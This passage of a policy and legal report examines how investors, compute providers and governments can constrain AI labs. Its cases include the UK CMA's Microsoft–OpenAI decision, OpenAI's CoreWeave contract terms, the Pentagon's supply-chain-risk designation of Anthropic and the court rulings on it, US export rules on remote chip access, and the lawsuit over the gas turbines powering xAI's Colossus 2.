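On November 19 Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft confirmed on the morning of November 21 that it would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the directors would be replaced.

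The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them. Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's support. But OpenAI's staff and executives organized the petition, and Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors. Microsoft gave its views on the new board through Altman, and those views were not decisive.

Microsoft had no vote on the board and could not stop the dismissal, but it could make the consequences severe for the board. It could offer jobs to the whole staff, and it already owned the supercomputers they used and had a license to much of OpenAI's technology. Few other employers could have let them resume their work so quickly. The published decision mentions no threat by Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's compute.

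Microsoft gained little lasting power over OpenAI's board. In December 2023 it got the right to appoint a non-voting observer, and it gave up that right in July 2024. By January 2025 the board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent.

Microsoft would have less to offer OpenAI's staff today, since OpenAI also trains its models on other companies' machines. In a similar walkout at Anthropic, employees who joined a competitor would lose the special shares that give them votes on a few matters. But the shares have no economic value, so losing them would be a weak deterrent.

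### What the CMA decided about OpenAI's dependence

The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its control of the lab's compute. That control had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds. The published decision omits most of the details for commercial reasons.

OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over "five critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. OpenAI wanted looser terms from Microsoft at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize Microsoft's power. But the CMA also found evidence of that power in Microsoft's internal documents.

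On March 5, 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control it, so the CMA could not review the partnership. The CMA gave particular weight to changes that had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for compute. Microsoft had announced these changes six weeks earlier, when it gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI.

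In a statement quoted in National Technology's *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, the CMA stressed that its decision did not settle whether the partnership harmed competition. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), lists no further action after April 2025. Microsoft acquired its 27% stake later that year, but it also gave up more of its exclusive rights.

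### The decisions on Anthropic

The CMA had already closed two cases about Anthropic. In September 2024 it found that it could not review Amazon's partnership because Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million and the two companies' combined market share was too small. It did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

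Anthropic would almost certainly pass the revenue test now. The threshold has risen to £100 million, but Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, and 1% of that from the UK would be enough. The CMA would still need to show that an investor had recently gained influence. Amazon's and Google's 2026 agreements are larger than anything the CMA considered in 2024.

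### Are the labs independent?

Microsoft told the CMA that OpenAI could act independently of Microsoft's interests and had done so. OpenAI had launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers, made a deal with Apple and added features that worked with Google's file storage. OpenAI said that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety and products. The CMA accepted that OpenAI had acted independently in several cases, including when it raised money from other investors.

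Anthropic also has many other sources of money, which makes it harder for any one investor to dictate terms by refusing to pay. Only $15 billion of its $65 billion funding round in May 2026 came from hyperscalers, and they had already committed that sum, according to an announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

Buying from competing suppliers is a weaker guarantee of independence. Anthropic can order from Google or Microsoft if Amazon delivers late, but both also need chips for their own products. The labs have good evidence that their investors do not run them, but they still depend on those investors for much of their next generation of machines.

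## Can a government cut off a lab through its provider?

A government can stop a lab's work by ordering its provider to switch off the machines. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave allows CoreWeave to suspend service to obey "a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires" it to do so, or a legally binding demand from a regulator.

### What counts as an order

The word "expressly" rules out most subpoenas, which usually demand documents or testimony. If a court ordered OpenAI to stop training a particular model, CoreWeave could not suspend service on that basis unless the order also required CoreWeave to cut off service. A regulator needs oversight authority over CoreWeave or a company in its group, so a demand from an agency with power only over OpenAI would not be enough.

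CoreWeave must notify OpenAI of a government order immediately unless the law forbids it, in which case OpenAI might learn of the order only when its machines stop. CoreWeave must also help OpenAI challenge a court or law-enforcement order if OpenAI wants to. The agreement doesn't mention this help for a regulator's demand, where CoreWeave has to cooperate only in mitigating the cause. OpenAI is therefore promised less support against a regulator, which may not need a judge's approval before it acts.

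A government could also learn about OpenAI's business through CoreWeave. CoreWeave may disclose confidential information, such as the size of OpenAI's orders, when a court or government body requires it. It must make commercially reasonable efforts to warn OpenAI, and OpenAI pays for any attempt to prevent the disclosure.

### Why a lab cannot negotiate its way out

CoreWeave cannot usefully promise to ignore a valid government order. US courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to break the law, and CoreWeave and its managers would face penalties if they kept such a promise. CoreWeave also promises OpenAI that it will comply with all laws that apply to its service.

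OpenAI continuously warrants to CoreWeave that it is not on any US list of prohibited parties, such as the Treasury's sanctions lists. If the government added OpenAI to one, OpenAI would be in breach of the agreement, and CoreWeave would probably need a license to keep serving it.

Using several providers protects a lab from an order to one of them, but the US government could send the same order to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The lab can negotiate with its providers over how soon it hears of an order, who helps it object, whether it still owes fees and how formal a demand has to be.

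Officials don't always issue orders. An official might instead phone CoreWeave's chief executive and ask the company to drop OpenAI. Because the request isn't binding, CoreWeave would breach the contract if it suspended service. But it could refuse to sign OpenAI's next order form, or offer its new chips to someone else first, and OpenAI might never find out why.

The US Constitution gives a lab some protection against this. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused a New York financial regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its political views. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But a lab would have to prove that the official threatened the provider and didn't just try to persuade it. The provider may be the only witness,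 and it may not want to testify against an important customer or regulator.

### How the Pentagon designated Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon pressured Anthropic through its contractors. The two had been negotiating how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

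On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) points out that neither man cited any legal authority. Hegseth also wrote that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

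Read literally, that sentence would have forced Anthropic's largest suppliers to choose between Anthropic and the military, because renting chips to Anthropic is a commercial activity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, and they share a Pentagon contract worth up to $9 billion with Oracle.

The formal notice, which Anthropic received on March 4, was much narrower. It concerned the use of Anthropic's products or services in the department's "covered procurements", as quoted in Anthropic's petition to the court (Anthropic, 2026). It took effect immediately and lasts until the defense secretary changes or ends it in writing.

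The notice therefore restricted what the Pentagon could buy, directly or through a contractor, but not what a contractor could sell to Anthropic. Amazon might have to keep Claude out of its work for the military, but could go on renting Trainium chips to Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) similarly warned contractors that they might receive instructions not to use Anthropic's products in their work on covered contracts.

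### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft did

The three hyperscalers followed the narrow version of the designation. Microsoft said on March 5 that its lawyers had concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon and keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Google and Amazon took much the same position the next day, and Microsoft later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

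These statements were mainly about selling Claude, not supplying Anthropic with machines. But there is no sign in the companies' contracts that they are pulling back from Anthropic. Google agreed to invest more in Anthropic that same month, and Amazon expanded its compute deal in April.

None of the three has announced that it withdrew capacity because of the designation. The evidence is weaker on whether any of them quietly gave Anthropic a later place in line for new chips, since that would leave no public trace. Anthropic's business was already worth far more to the companies than the shared Pentagon contract, which gave them a strong commercial reason to resist. A smaller lab might not get the same support.

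At a court hearing in March, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from using Anthropic for work unrelated to the Pentagon. By then, contractors had spent almost a month deciding how seriously to take Hegseth's post, and a cautious company could have dropped Anthropic without a binding order.

### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon sent two letters, each based on a different law, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

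| Law the Pentagon used | Court | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defense supply chains | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocked the designation temporarily on March 26, then ruled largely for Anthropic in August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on supply-chain security in federal purchasing | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to pause the designation on April 8, then upheld it by two votes to one on September 25 |

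The California court decided that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public comments on the safe use of Claude, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The D.C. Circuit, ruling on the other law, gave Defense Secretary Hegseth much more discretion. It found that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

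Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to treat the continued integration of Claude into its systems as a national-security risk covered by the law, Press Rundown reported. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objected that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. (CCIA is a trade association that represents large technology companies, so its members have a direct interest in a narrower rule.)

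Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

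The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic loses, the judgment supports only the narrow restriction on Pentagon work and does not let the Pentagon stop Amazon from renting chips to Anthropic.

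### How the US limits Chinese labs' access to chips

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 affects the supply of compute. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, wants to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad that they could not legally import. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

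Until then, export law had treated renting a computer differently from shipping one. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab could therefore use, for example, Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not have brought to Beijing.

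Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. By comparison, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips in June.

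A provider cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work across several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that work together over a network. The rule also applies if a provider bought the chips for another customer and later rents them to a Chinese customer.

Data centers that already supply Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". These could limit the provider's own supply of chips, which most providers need more than they need any one tenant.

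The Chinese lab Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Moonshot might still find providers that get licenses or stay below the threshold.

Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, and a source said the rule could delay it into 2027. But the model was already late, partly because US labs had become better at stopping other developers from training on their models' answers.

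Some of the lost capacity may go to US labs. The Business Times also reported that Asian data center operators were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, though other changes in the market could explain the fall.

The rule doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose headquarters are in San Francisco. But it shows that the US government can cut off a lab by regulating data centers, even where it has no authority over the lab itself.

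### The lawsuit over Colossus 2's gas turbines

A court order can also reduce a lab's compute when the case isn't about the lab. SpaceX runs gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, which holds some of the chips it rents to Anthropic. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued SpaceX's AI business, xAI, for running the turbines without air-pollution permits that the NAACP says the law requires.

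In May 2026 the NAACP and environmental groups asked a federal judge to stop xAI from running dozens of turbines until it had permits and pollution controls. The two sides disagree about whether the turbines count as mobile equipment, which faces different rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026), the NAACP replied that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long.

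Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and a Pentagon AI official all supported dismissing the Southaven lawsuit against xAI. xAI told an appeals court that the military relied on Grok to choose targets. By supporting xAI, the federal government was defending the power supply of machines that Anthropic rents while it fought Anthropic in other courts.

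Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30, Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The turbine ruling removed one of xAI's main defenses, but neither ruling required xAI to turn anything off or decided whether it had broken the law.

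TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* warned in July that the suit could endanger part of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. TMTPost expected that a court would probably shut the turbines down until xAI had permits, but might give the company time to comply. If Colossus 2 lost some of its power, SpaceX would have to decide whether to turn off Anthropic's chips or its own, unless its unpublished contracts already specify which.

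Under the CoreWeave agreement, OpenAI would have a good argument that CoreWeave could not rely on the clause about court orders, because an order to stop a turbine does not expressly require anyone to suspend a customer. CoreWeave might call the loss of power an event beyond its control, but that excuse would probably fail if it had neglected to get a permit. OpenAI could then claim damages, up to any cap that applied, but it still wouldn't have the machines.

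### Should governments have this power?

The best argument for letting a government cut off a lab through its provider is that nobody else may be able to stop the lab in time. CoreWeave has promised not to look at what OpenAI runs, and it may not terminate the contract over misuse. If OpenAI were training a dangerous model and refused to stop, an order to its providers would be one of the few ways to enforce the law quickly. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), pointing out that large numbers of chips are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms, and that few companies make the chips.

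The argument is even stronger for foreign labs. The United States cannot order Moonshot to do anything in Beijing, but it can set conditions for companies that want American chips.

The argument against this power is that officials could punish a lab without proving anything against it. A provider has less reason than the lab to fight an order, particularly if it also wants government contracts, export licenses or permits for power plants. In the Anthropic dispute, a court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its speech. Hegseth's post went further than the formal notice, and if the hyperscalers had obeyed it, Anthropic would have lost most of its machines.

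Courts can correct an abuse, but they may take too long. Anthropic waited about three weeks for the first ruling in its favor and more than six months for the D.C. Circuit's decision. It could survive the wait because it had lost government customers but still had its compute. A lab without compute for six months would probably lose most of its users to competitors, even if it won its case.

A government could keep the power and reduce this danger by putting every demand in writing, notifying the lab as well as the provider, and giving the lab a hearing before the shutdown except in an emergency. Under OpenAI's contract, CoreWeave has to wait for a binding demand and normally has to tell OpenAI about it, but only the law can guarantee the hearing.
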